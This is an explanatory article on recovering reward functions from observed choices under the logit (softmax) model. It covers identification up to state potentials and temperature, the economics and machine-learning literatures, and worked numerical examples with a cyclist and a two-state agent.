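# Recovering reward functions from observed choices under a logit model: what is identified, what must be normalised, and how errors reach the policy

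## What is the logit model of choice, and what is a reward in it?

The logit model is a statistical model of choice among a finite number of options. Each option has a value, and options with higher values are more likely to be chosen, though even the worst has some chance. Economists use the model to study how people choose jobs, cars and ways of getting to work. Computer scientists call the same formula softmax, and it is their usual model of an agent that chooses with some randomness. When today's choice affects tomorrow's, an option's value includes both what it brings immediately, which is the reward, and what it leads to later. An observer who records only the choices can try to infer the reward from them. Economists call this estimating a dynamic discrete choice model, and machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning.

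### One chooser and one observer

Every Monday, a woman who cycles to work either rides her bicycle for another week or leaves it at a shop for servicing. A neighbour sees the bicycle's condition and which she chooses, but not how much she minds a grinding chain or a repair bill.

The condition of the bicycle, smooth or worn, is the *state*, s. Riding and servicing are the *actions*, a. Her *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability that she takes action a in state s; she might ride a worn bicycle on 53 Mondays out of 100. The *reward*, r(s,a), is what she gains immediately. It could be 1 for a week on a smooth bicycle, 0 for a week on a worn one, and −1 for a week of servicing, when she has to pay the bill and take the bus. The *transition probabilities*, P(s'|s,a), are the chances of each state next Monday. A smooth bicycle that she rides has an even chance of being worn a week later, a worn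 one stays worn if she rides it, and a serviced one always comes back smooth. The *discount factor*, γ, is the weight she gives to next week relative to this one. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 next Monday counts for 0.9 today. Together, these form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that next week's chances depend only on the present state and action.

The reward is a number in a model, and the cyclist acts as if she were adding up rewards. A reward need not be money or pleasure, and she need not have it in mind.

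Two more quantities link the reward to her behaviour. The *state value*, V(s), is the value of being in state s before she chooses. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), with the sum over next states s'.

The *logit rule* turns action values into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/τ), with the sum over all actions a'.

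The *temperature* τ controls how noisy her choices are. At a very high temperature she picks almost at random, and near zero she almost always takes the best action.

With the cyclist's numbers and τ = 1, a smooth bicycle has a state value of 7.43 and a worn one 6.43 (the equation behind these figures comes below). Servicing a worn bicycle is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 7.43 = 5.69, and riding it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6.43 = 5.79, so under the logit rule she rides it 53 percent of the time and services it 47 percent. She services it almost as often as she rides it, although the reward for servicing is a full point lower, because servicing makes later weeks better. Inferring from the near-even split that she finds the two weeks about equally pleasant would miss that one-point difference. If she cared nothing for the future (γ = 0), she would ride the worn bicycle 73 percent of the time.

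### Shocks that only the chooser sees

Economists' explanation of why people would choose by this formula starts from a problem that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy is deterministic, ties aside, because one action has the highest value in each state and a rational agent always takes it. But real people in the same recorded state do different things, and a deterministic model gives a record of such choices a probability of zero.

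The repair is to suppose that the chooser sees more than the observer. On any given Monday the cyclist knows the weather forecast, the state of her knees and whether she has a free evening. Add a shock ε(a) to the reward of each action, visible to her and hidden from the neighbour. Three assumptions make the mathematics work. The shock simply adds to the reward. Nature draws it afresh for every action and every week, so that it carries no information about later shocks or states (a knee that stays sore for a month breaks this). And it follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, which with mean zero and scale τ has the form

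Prob(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/τ − κ)), where κ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

The cyclist now takes the action with the highest total, Q(s,a) + ε(a). To find how often each action wins, write w(a) for exp(Q(s,a)/τ), W for the sum of these weights over all actions, and u for exp(−x/τ − κ). The probability that the total of action a stays below x is then exp(−w(a)u). The shocks are independent, so the probability that every total stays below x is the product of such terms, exp(−Wu). That is another Gumbel distribution with the same scale, shifted up by τ log W. Its mean, the value that she expects before the shocks arrive, is therefore

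V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

Action a is chosen with a total of x if every other total is below x, which has probability exp(−(W − w(a))u). Averaging over the possible values of a's own total means integrating w(a)exp(−Wu) over u from zero to infinity, which gives w(a)/W. This is exactly the logit rule. The agent always chooses the action with the highest total, and its choices look random only because the neighbour cannot see everything that goes into the totals.

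Putting the formula for V into the definition of Q gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) τ log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/τ).

This equation has the log-sum where the ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q(s',a'). The log-sum is a softened maximum: it exceeds the largest action value by at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Putting any guess at Q into the right-hand side gives a new guess whose largest error is at most γ times the previous one. So a reward, together with P, γ and τ, determines one policy. Recovering the reward from the policy is much harder, because more than one reward leads to the same policy.

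The Gumbel assumption is partly a convenience. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive but defend it because it saves computation, since normally distributed shocks, for instance, give no closed formula. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) recounts that the economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse of the derivation above: if independent, identically distributed shocks produce softmax choices, they must be Gumbel shocks (given a technical condition on the range of values). His proof does not show that people have such shocks.

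### An agent that values entropy

In the usual machine learning derivation, the agent chooses its action probabilities directly, with no hidden shocks. It maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + τH(π), the reward plus a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is zero when one action is certain and log 2, about 0.69, for an even split between two actions.

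In a single state this comes down to choosing probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a)Q(s,a) + τH(q).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the objective. So Q(s,a) − τ log q(a) must be the same for every action, which makes q(a) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), the logit rule again. Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), which is the same V as before and so gives the same soft Bellman equation.

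Kang states as a theorem that if the shocks have mean zero and their scale equals the weight on entropy, both accounts give the same Q, policy and distribution of recorded states and actions for a given reward and discount factor. A nonzero mean shifts every action value by the same constant and does not change the policy. We therefore cannot tell from any amount of such choice data whether the cyclist has private reasons or likes to mix.

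The coincidence arises because the entropy bonus equals the average shock of the actions the agent chooses. The agent takes an action with a low Q only in weeks when that action's shock is unusually large, and the average shock of an action in the weeks when the agent takes it is −τ log π(a|s). The cyclist services a smooth bicycle on about 17 percent of Mondays, and on those Mondays the shock in favour of servicing averages 1.74. On the other 83 percent, the shock in favour of riding averages 0.19. Over all Mondays, the chosen action's shock averages 0.46, which is the entropy of an 83–17 split.

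The two accounts differ in what they imply about how well off the agent is. If a state offers n actions with the same Q, the formula gives V = Q + τ log n, so adding a second, equally good action to a single one raises V by τ log 2. If the shocks are real tastes, the agent does gain from the second action, because it can take whichever option suits it better that day. The gain is harder to justify if the agent only has a bonus for spreading its probabilities. Rawat and Rust write that it is not clear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, offers a reason by treating the bonus as the value of being able to choose, compared with having a lottery with the same odds imposed from outside, but that argument is about how to design agents, not how people behave.

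Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, can be confused with the logit model because it also uses a softmax. It applies the softmax to the Q of the ordinary Bellman equation, so a writer who uses the term "softmax" has to specify which Q goes into it. The agent in the Bayesian model plans as if it will choose perfectly from next week on, but it still makes errors. Under that assumption, servicing a worn bicycle is the better action, and with a softmax over those values the cyclist rides it 44 percent of the time, against 53 percent in the logit model.

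### Luce's axiom and costly attention

The formula is older than either derivation. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Pitis uses a slightly stronger version, in which the odds depend only on the difference d between the two action values, through some function ψ(d). With three actions, the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third must equal the odds of the first against the third, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(d/τ), which give the logit rule. The argument needs at least three actions, because with only two, many other rules satisfy the axiom. To derive the entropy bonus as well, Pitis needs a further axiom,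 that an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if the action disappeared. He concedes that this axiom is strong and that much of the proof depends on it.

A third justification comes from the effort of learning about the options. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay consider someone who faces a single choice and does not know what the options are worth. The person can study them first, but each unit of information, in Shannon's sense, reduces the person's payoff by λ. Choices are noisy because some uncertainty is not worth removing. The best strategy gives choice probabilities proportional to exp((v + α)/λ), where v is the true payoff of an option and α reflects how promising it looked beforehand. If all options look alike in advance, the α terms cancel and leave the standard logit with temperature λ.

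This result depends on Shannon's measure. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given prior belief, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model, of which logit is one. The argument also covers only a single choice. For a sequence of choices, as Rawat and Rust point out, the agent's changing beliefs would have to become part of the state, and the model would differ from the one above.

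### Two literatures with one model

Economists worked on this problem first. McFadden turned Luce's formula into a method for analysing data in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1973. The method dealt with single choices until John Rust extended it in 1987 to people who look ahead, which brought in the soft Bellman equation. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to use observed choice frequencies directly, so that an analyst does not have to solve the whole decision problem for each candidate reward.

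Machine learning researchers took up the problem in order to build agents. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it for exactly optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Because there were many, they preferred the reward under which the expert beats every alternative by the widest margin. This approach suits noisy demonstrators poorly. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the behaviour with the highest entropy among all behaviour that matches the expert's average record. Their method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes held back for testing. This first version counted the entropy of whole paths, including randomness from the environment, which made the modelled agent too risk-seeking. Ziebart's 2010 version counts only the randomness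 in the agent's own choices, which leads to the soft Bellman equation.

So by 2010 two fields had derived the same equations, more than twenty years apart and with few terms in common. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, proved that Rust's estimation method and Ziebart's are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Rawat and Rust's article, published in August 2026, surveys the two literatures together; Rust was one of the founders of the economic one. The fields still use different terms, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) translates several of them.

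| Quantity | In economics | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | Conditional choice probability | Stochastic policy |
| Reward, r | Utility or flow payoff | Reward |
| Action value, Q | Choice-specific value function | Soft Q-function |
| State value, V | Inclusive value, Emax or log-sum | Soft value function |
| Temperature, τ | Scale of the taste shocks | Temperature or entropy weight |
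| Q − V | Choice-specific value net of the value before choosing | Advantage |

The last row is important because taking logarithms of the logit rule gives Q(s,a) − V(s) = τ log π(a|s), which relates observed behaviour to the unobserved values.

### Why anyone wants the reward

A policy is much easier to estimate than a reward. In its simplest form, imitation learning only fits π(a|s) to the recorded pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the cyclist is maximising anything. Her policy is all a forecaster needs as long as nothing around her changes.

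Suppose she buys a better chain, so that a week of riding wears out a smooth bicycle one time in ten instead of one in two. The neighbour's table of probabilities describes the old chain. If he has her reward, he can put the new transition probabilities into the soft Bellman equation and solve it again. She will now service a worn bicycle on 58 percent of Mondays, up from 47, because each service gives her a longer smooth spell. The forecast depends on his having the right reward, because other rewards that fit the old record just as well can give different forecasts for the new chain.

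McFadden publicly tested this kind of forecast in the early 1970s, when the San Francisco Bay Area was building a new rail system, BART, and had no data on people choosing to ride it. He recalled in Access Magazine that he wanted an "acid test" of whether the model could predict demand for an entirely new kind of transport. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, the official forecast of BART's share was 15 percent and his was 6.3 percent. The actual share was about 6 percent. Rawat and Rust cite similar later successes, in which economists estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict how the treated group would behave.

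When a tax has gone up and down many times, an analyst can sometimes estimate its effect with simpler statistics and no theory of preferences. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly changed, so past data show little about its effect. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

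The second reason for wanting a reward is to measure how much better off someone is, because choice probabilities contain no measure of gain or loss. With the reward, the neighbour can calculate that the better chain raises the value of a smooth bicycle from 7.43 to 10.12, where 1 is the value of riding smoothly rather than roughly for one week.

The third reason is to have a machine act on the reward. A programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg has no obvious formula for a good one, but can collect demonstrations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Matt Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

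Imitation can also fail in machines. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) used an imitation method to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, then disabled two of its legs. The imitated gait failed completely. A second ant, trained on a reward that Fu's group had recovered from demonstrations, learned a new way to crawl.

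## Which reward functions explain the same choices equally well?

The neighbour can learn the cyclist's policy by counting choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observed frequencies converge to the true policy and transition probabilities, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other. But even if the record were endless and the neighbour knew π, P, γ and τ exactly, he still could not work out the reward. Not knowing τ creates a separate problem, discussed next.

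We can check this by hand with a smaller example than the bicycle. An agent moves between two states, 1 and 2. In each state it can stay or switch, and both actions always work. It stays with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. Its discount factor is 0.5 and its temperature is 1.

### From choices to action values

Dividing the logit rule for one action by the logit rule for another cancels the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

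τ log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a').

In state 1 the agent is four times as likely to stay as to switch, so staying has the higher action value by log 4, or 1.386. In state 2 the two action values are equal. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method relies on a relation of this kind. If the hidden shocks follow some other known distribution, the left-hand side becomes a different function of the probabilities, but the probabilities still give the differences between action values within a state. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) start from this fact in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*.

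The observed choices do not determine the level of the action values. Action values of 1.386 and 0 fit the choices in state 1, and so do 101.386 and 100. Raising both by 100 also raises the state value V(1) by 100, since V is the log-sum-exp of the action values. In the equation Q(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s), the observer knows τ log π(a|s) but has no information about V(s).

In a one-off choice this would hardly matter. With γ = 0 an action value is just a reward, so the observer would know exactly how much more the agent gains from one action than from another. When the future counts, he has to subtract it to get back to the reward:

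r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

Staying in state 1 leads to state 1 and switching leads to state 2, so he must subtract a different unknown from each action value. The result is

r(1,stay) − r(1,switch) = 1.386 − 0.5 × (V(1) − V(2)).

If the value of state 1 exceeds that of state 2 by more than 2.77, the right-hand side is negative. Switching then has a higher immediate reward than staying, even though the agent stays four times out of five.

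### A reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's first theorem makes this exact. Take a policy that gives every action a positive probability, a discount factor below 1, and any function v of the state. There is exactly one reward for which the agent follows this policy and has v as its state values:

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

The policy π and the agent's state values v together determine any reward that explains π. By the logit rule, the action values must be Q(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s). By the definition of Q, the reward is Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'). Substituting for Q gives r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

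To check that this reward produces π, we substitute Q(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) into the soft Bellman equation. The log-sum of these action values is v(s), because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The right-hand side is therefore r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), which equals Q(s,a) by the formula for r. Since the equation has only one solution, this Q is the agent's, and v is its state value. The v(s) term cancels in the logit rule, so the agent's choice probabilities are π.

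Cao and colleagues prove this second half another way, using the difference between the agent's true state values and v. They show that the largest difference across states is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest difference cannot be negative.

An observer can therefore choose any state values and find a reward that produces them. Here are three such rewards for the two-state agent.

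| State and action | Probability | Reward if v(1) = 0, v(2) = 0 | Reward if v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 | Reward if v(1) = 4, v(2) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.277 | 1.777 |
| 1, switch | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.609 | 2.391 |
| 2, stay | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 2, switch | 0.5 | −0.693 | −1.193 | −2.693 |

The first reward is log π. If both state values are zero, each action value equals its reward, so the exponential of each action value is the observed probability of that action. These probabilities sum to 1 in each state, and the state value is the log of that sum, which is 0. The zero state values are therefore consistent, and the resulting policy is the observed one.

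For the second reward, the action values in state 1 are 0.277 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.777 for staying and −0.609 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.609 for switching. Their exponentials are 2.175 and 0.544, which add up to 2.718. The logarithm of this sum is 1, which matches v(1), and the probability of staying is 2.175/2.718 = 0.8. In state 2, the action values are −0.693 for staying and −1.193 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.693 for switching, so each action has probability 0.5 and the state value is 0.

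Under the first of these rewards, the two states are equally good for the agent. Under the third, state 1 is much better, and the agent stays there even though switching has a higher immediate reward. A fourth reward, with v(2) far above v(1), would make state 2 better and give leaving state 1 a very low reward. So the observer cannot tell which state is better for the agent, or even which of two actions in the same state has the higher reward.

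### What the equivalent rewards have in common

Two reward functions that explain the same choices equally well differ by c(s) − γE[c(s')|s,a], where the *state potential* c is the difference between their value functions. Adding the same number k to every reward is the special case where c equals k/(1 − γ) in every state.

Such a term does not change behaviour because its discounted total is the same whatever the agent does. If an agent in state s had no other reward, it would receive c(s) now and lose γc(s') on average. One period later it would receive c(s'), which is worth γc(s') today and cancels the loss. Later losses cancel in the same way, leaving a total of c(s). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the converse for problems with a last period. If a reward never makes one action better than another, whatever policy the agent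 follows, it must have this form.

Two courses of action that begin in the same state have their totals shifted by the same c(s), so the difference between them is identified. For example, starting from state 1, staying there for ever has a discounted total of −0.446 under the first reward in the table, 0.554 under the second and 3.554 under the third. Switching once and then staying in state 2 for ever has totals of −2.303, −1.303 and 1.697. Staying is better by 1.856 under all three rewards. Magnac and Thesmar prove that one difference of this sort is identified in their model, between two courses that begin with different actions, take the same fixed action next period and then follow the best available actions. Differences between courses that begin in different states are not identified.

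A reward function has |S||A| values, one for each action in each state. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) free values, which leaves |S| degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined. The two-state agent has four rewards and two free probabilities, so two degrees of freedom are undetermined. With 1,000 states and ten actions, 1,000 of the 10,000 are undetermined. Watching the agent for longer gives more precise estimates of the probabilities but does not reduce this number.

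When several reward functions explain the same choices equally well, the likelihood has no single peak. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that adding a potential to the reward, with the matching change in the value function, still satisfies the soft Bellman equation and leaves the likelihood the same. A numerical search for the best fit can therefore stop at any of these equally likely rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the only changes in the weights that no record of choices can detect are those that only add a potential or only alter the reward in situations the agent never reaches. Using just a few features may remove the ambiguity by ruling out both kinds of change.

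Some settings leave more freedom than this. If the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, an observer can also move reward between possible next states. The cyclist's reward of 1 for a week on a smooth bicycle could be 2 if the bicycle stays smooth and 0 if it wears out. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 1, and only the average enters Q. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If the problem has a last period and the reward may change over time, the observer can choose a separate v for each date before the end. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding formula.

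### Earlier forms of the result

Economists knew of the problem long before 2021. Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of Markov decision processes*, showed that a broad class of changes to the reward does not affect the solution of an infinite-horizon model. Magnac and Thesmar then used a two-period model to work out how much the choices leave undetermined. In their model, the observer fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future value of one reference action in every state. Whatever these fixed values are, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the choices.

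That leaves one free number for each state in each period, which agrees with the later count. Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Magnac and Thesmar's theorem holds for any known continuous distribution of shocks, but they prove it only for two periods and remark that it extends to any finite number. Cao and colleagues' theorem requires the logit form but covers an infinite horizon.

In machine learning, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell reached the same expression in 1999 by asking which extra rewards a programmer can give a learning agent without changing what is optimal for it. They proved that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state, preserves the optimal policies in every environment. This is called *potential-based shaping*. When Φ = −c, the average of the added reward over next states is the term above.

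Their theorem concerns agents that always choose the best action, and it identifies the reward changes guaranteed to preserve the policy in every environment. In one particular environment, many other changes also preserve such an agent's policy. Cao and colleagues point out that for a logit agent, with γ, τ and P fixed, only potential-based changes do so.

### The logarithm of the policy

Rawat and Rust call the reward τ log π (log π when τ = 1, as in both examples) a "trivial estimator" because it fits any policy perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call it "myopic" because it gives every state a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one next state to another. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) obtains it from the true reward by adding the potential c(s) = −V(s). *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized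 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all other compatible rewards relative to it.

This reward function can badly misrepresent what someone wants. When the cyclist's bicycle is worn, it assigns −0.64 to riding and −0.74 to servicing. Her true rewards differ by one point, but a neighbour who took these numbers as her tastes would see a difference of only 0.10. He would also conclude that a smooth bicycle is worth no more to her than a worn one, and would wrongly conclude that a better chain would not change what she does.

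He could not discover his mistake from the record, because log π reproduces her choices for any discount factor and any transition probabilities. Every state has a value of zero under this reward, so how heavily she weighs the future and which state comes next make no difference to her choices. For the same reason, choices alone do not identify the discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar attribute this point to the economist Charles Manski, who showed in 1993 that for every model of a forward-looking agent there is a static model that fits equally well.

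More elaborate methods can give the same result. The method Fu's group used for the disabled ant trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and derives a reward from the classifier's score. Kang shows that if the training succeeds completely, the score equals log π, which an observer could have obtained by counting choices. To get a transferable reward from this method, Fu's group had to assume more, including that the reward depends only on the state.

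### An agent that always takes the best action

One might expect a perfectly consistent agent to be easier to read than a noisy one. It is harder.

An agent with the first reward in the table, but no shocks and no entropy bonus, always stays in state 1. In state 2 it always switches, because staying forever would bring a discounted total reward of −1.386, while switching and then staying in state 1 brings −0.916. The logit agent with the same reward is equally likely to stay or switch in state 2. Staying there is more attractive to the logit agent because its choices are more evenly spread in state 2 than in state 1, which earns it a larger entropy bonus.

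The other two rewards in the table lead to the same noiseless behaviour, because a potential shifts all totals from a given state equally. An observer who has seen only the logit agent can therefore predict what a noiseless agent with the same reward would do.

Now suppose he has watched only the twin. He knows that staying is at least as good as switching in state 1, and that switching is at least as good as staying in state 2. Written in terms of the rewards, this is

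1.5 r(1,stay) ≥ r(1,switch) + 0.5 r(2,switch),

0.5 r(1,stay) + 0.5 r(2,switch) ≥ r(2,stay).

If a reward function only has to make the observed actions optimal, any constant reward, including zero, qualifies because it makes every action optimal. A reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for all others also qualifies. Russell noted in 1998 that this makes the problem ill-posed. In 2000, Ng and Russell chose among the qualifying rewards by preferring the one with the widest margin between the observed actions and the alternatives.

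No constant reward can explain the logit agent's choices, because with the same reward for everything it would stay in state 1 half the time, and it stays 80 percent of the time. The frequency of its mistakes determines the gap between its action values, which is 1.386 in state 1 and would be 2.197 if it stayed 90 percent of the time. Its choices therefore give two equations, which restrict the possible rewards to a plane in the four-dimensional space. The twin stays every time, however small or large the gap is, so its choices give only two inequalities and leave a solid region of possible rewards.

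Skalse and colleagues rank data sources by ambiguity. One source is no more ambiguous than another if the second also cannot separate any two rewards that the first cannot separate. By this definition, the logit policy is less ambiguous than the optimal policy. They apply the same test to uses of the reward. If the reward is needed only to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, every reward in the table will work, and the missing numbers do not matter.

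The observer needs to know which noise model the agent follows. Potentials also have no effect on the choices of Ramachandran and Amir's agent, which does not foresee its own errors, but a different family of rewards explains the same choices. Given any reward in the table, the noiseless action values in state 2 differ by 0.235, and this agent would switch 56 percent of the time. No reward produces the observed 80 percent and 50 percent under both models, so an observer who assumes the wrong model will find a reward that fits the observed choices perfectly but cannot be the agent's.

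## Why can the size of a reward not be told apart from the noise in the choices?

So far the observer has known the temperature τ, but in practice he has to guess it. Suppose someone faces the same one-off choice many times and takes A rather than B on 80 percent of occasions. The odds are four to one, so under the logit rule A's reward exceeds B's by τ log 4, or 1.386τ. The gap could be 1.386 with little noise (τ = 1) or 13.86 with a lot of noise (τ = 10). Both give the same 80 percent, so the observer can't tell them apart from the choices. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes this ambiguity in two-player games, where a highly rational agent playing for low stakes behaves exactly like a highly irrational one playing for high stakes.

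### Scaling both together

The same thing happens when choices have later effects. Take an agent with reward r and temperature τ, and multiply both by a positive number k. If we try kQ as the new action values, the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

k r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) kτ log Σ exp(kQ(s',a')/(kτ)).

The factor k cancels inside the exponential and factors out of everything else, so the whole expression is k times the old right-hand side, or kQ(s,a). Since the equation has only one solution, the new action values and state values are k times the old ones. The choice probabilities depend only on Q/τ, so they do not change.

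If the cyclist's rewards were 10, 0 and −10 and her temperature were 10, the state value would be 74.3 for a smooth bicycle and 64.3 for a worn one, and she would still ride the worn one 53 percent of the time. The argument does not depend on P or γ, so the neighbour would learn nothing about k even if he watched her with the old chain, the better chain and a hundred others.

An unknown temperature therefore adds one degree of freedom to those that state potentials leave. The rewards that fit the choices are τ log π(a|s) plus a potential, where τ can now be any positive number. For the two-state agent, the possible rewards fill half of a three-dimensional space, instead of the plane they lay on when τ was known. Changing τ gives no new rewards if the agent takes every action equally often, because log π is then a constant and the potential can already include any constant.

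Analysts usually set τ = 1, which fixes the unit of reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* does this and reads every reward and policy value in that unit. If the noise comes from hidden shocks, the unit is tied to the size of those shocks. Economists often write the logit rule with a *scale parameter* μ, which is 1/τ. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of a Gumbel shock as π²/(6μ²), where π is the number 3.14, so its standard deviation is 1.28τ. The difference between two independent shocks has a standard deviation of 1.81τ. Someone who takes A 80 percent of the time therefore prefers it by 0.76 of that standard deviation, whatever τ is. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a software manual, lists shifts of scale and shifts of location as the two aspects of identification that matter in specifying a choice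 model. A shift of location adds the same constant to the utility of every option.

Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, warns that a parameter still exists even if data cannot identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a particular context. Suppose the 80 percent figure comes from a quiet survey room, and the same person's choices are twice as noisy in a crowded shop. The odds in favour of A fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which reduces its share to 67 percent. An analyst who kept τ = 1 would forecast 80 percent, and might then mistake the lower share for a change in the person's tastes.

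### What a change of unit leaves alone

Multiplying every reward by k preserves the order of any two totals and the ratio of any two differences. We can therefore recover any quantity that neither this scaling nor potentials change, even without knowing τ. In state 1, the two-state agent's action value is 1.386τ higher for staying than for switching, and staying there for ever yields 1.856τ more than switching once and then staying in state 2. Without τ, we cannot say how large either advantage is, but the second is 1.34 times the first. Scaling also leaves the best policy for a noiseless agent unchanged, so a machine that only has to maximise the recovered reward does not need k.

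Ratios are most useful when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose a commuter's choices among trains and buses give weights of −0.04 per minute and −0.20 per euro at τ = 1. At τ = 10 the weights would be −0.4 and −2. Either way, she would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or 12 euros to save an hour. Economists call this her *willingness to pay*, and it is often the quantity they want to estimate.

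Virk and colleagues tested how accurately such ratios can be estimated. Their method first estimates the feature weights divided by the temperature τ, then separates the weights from τ by assuming a length for the weight vector. In simulated games with 20 actions for each player and eight features, they tried lengths from one tenth to ten times the true length. An error in the length makes the estimated temperature wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features stayed accurate throughout.

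All of this assumes that τ is the same for every choice. Suppose someone takes A over B 80 percent of the time, and B over C 80 percent of the time. With a common τ, the two gaps in reward are equal, and she should take A over C 94 percent of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops the assumption. In its model, people give each comparison a different amount of attention, which works like a separate τ for each pair, and they may also lean towards a default. With suitable defaults, any rewards fit the data. Without defaults, any rewards that put each pair in the right order fit, so the gap between B and C could be ten times the gap between A and B. More data of the same kind would not narrow down the rewards in either case.

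### Comparing people and data sets

Suppose Ana chooses A 80 percent of the time and Ben chooses it 90 percent of the time. Ana's reward gap is 1.386 times her temperature, and Ben's is 2.197 times his. Ben may like A more than Ana does, or he may choose with less noise.

The same difficulty arises when a recovered reward is added to something in other units. Suppose A costs the town council 5 euros more than B each time Ana takes it. Her gain from A is 1.39 euros if one unit of τ is worth 1 euro to her, which is less than the cost, but 13.86 euros if one unit is worth 10 euros, which is more. We can't tell from her choices alone what a unit is worth to her in euros, so we can't tell whether her gain exceeds the cost.

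Market researchers encountered this problem when they compared surveys with sales. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, pointed out that the unit of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the variance of the errors, and that researchers did not generally recognise this. Suppose the commuter's survey answers give −0.04 per minute and −0.20 per euro, and her ticket purchases give −0.02 and −0.10. The ratio is the same in both, so the smaller coefficients could mean that she minds delays and fares half as much when she buys tickets, or that her purchases contain twice as much noise. A researcher who compared the coefficients directly would miss the second explanation, which fits equally well.

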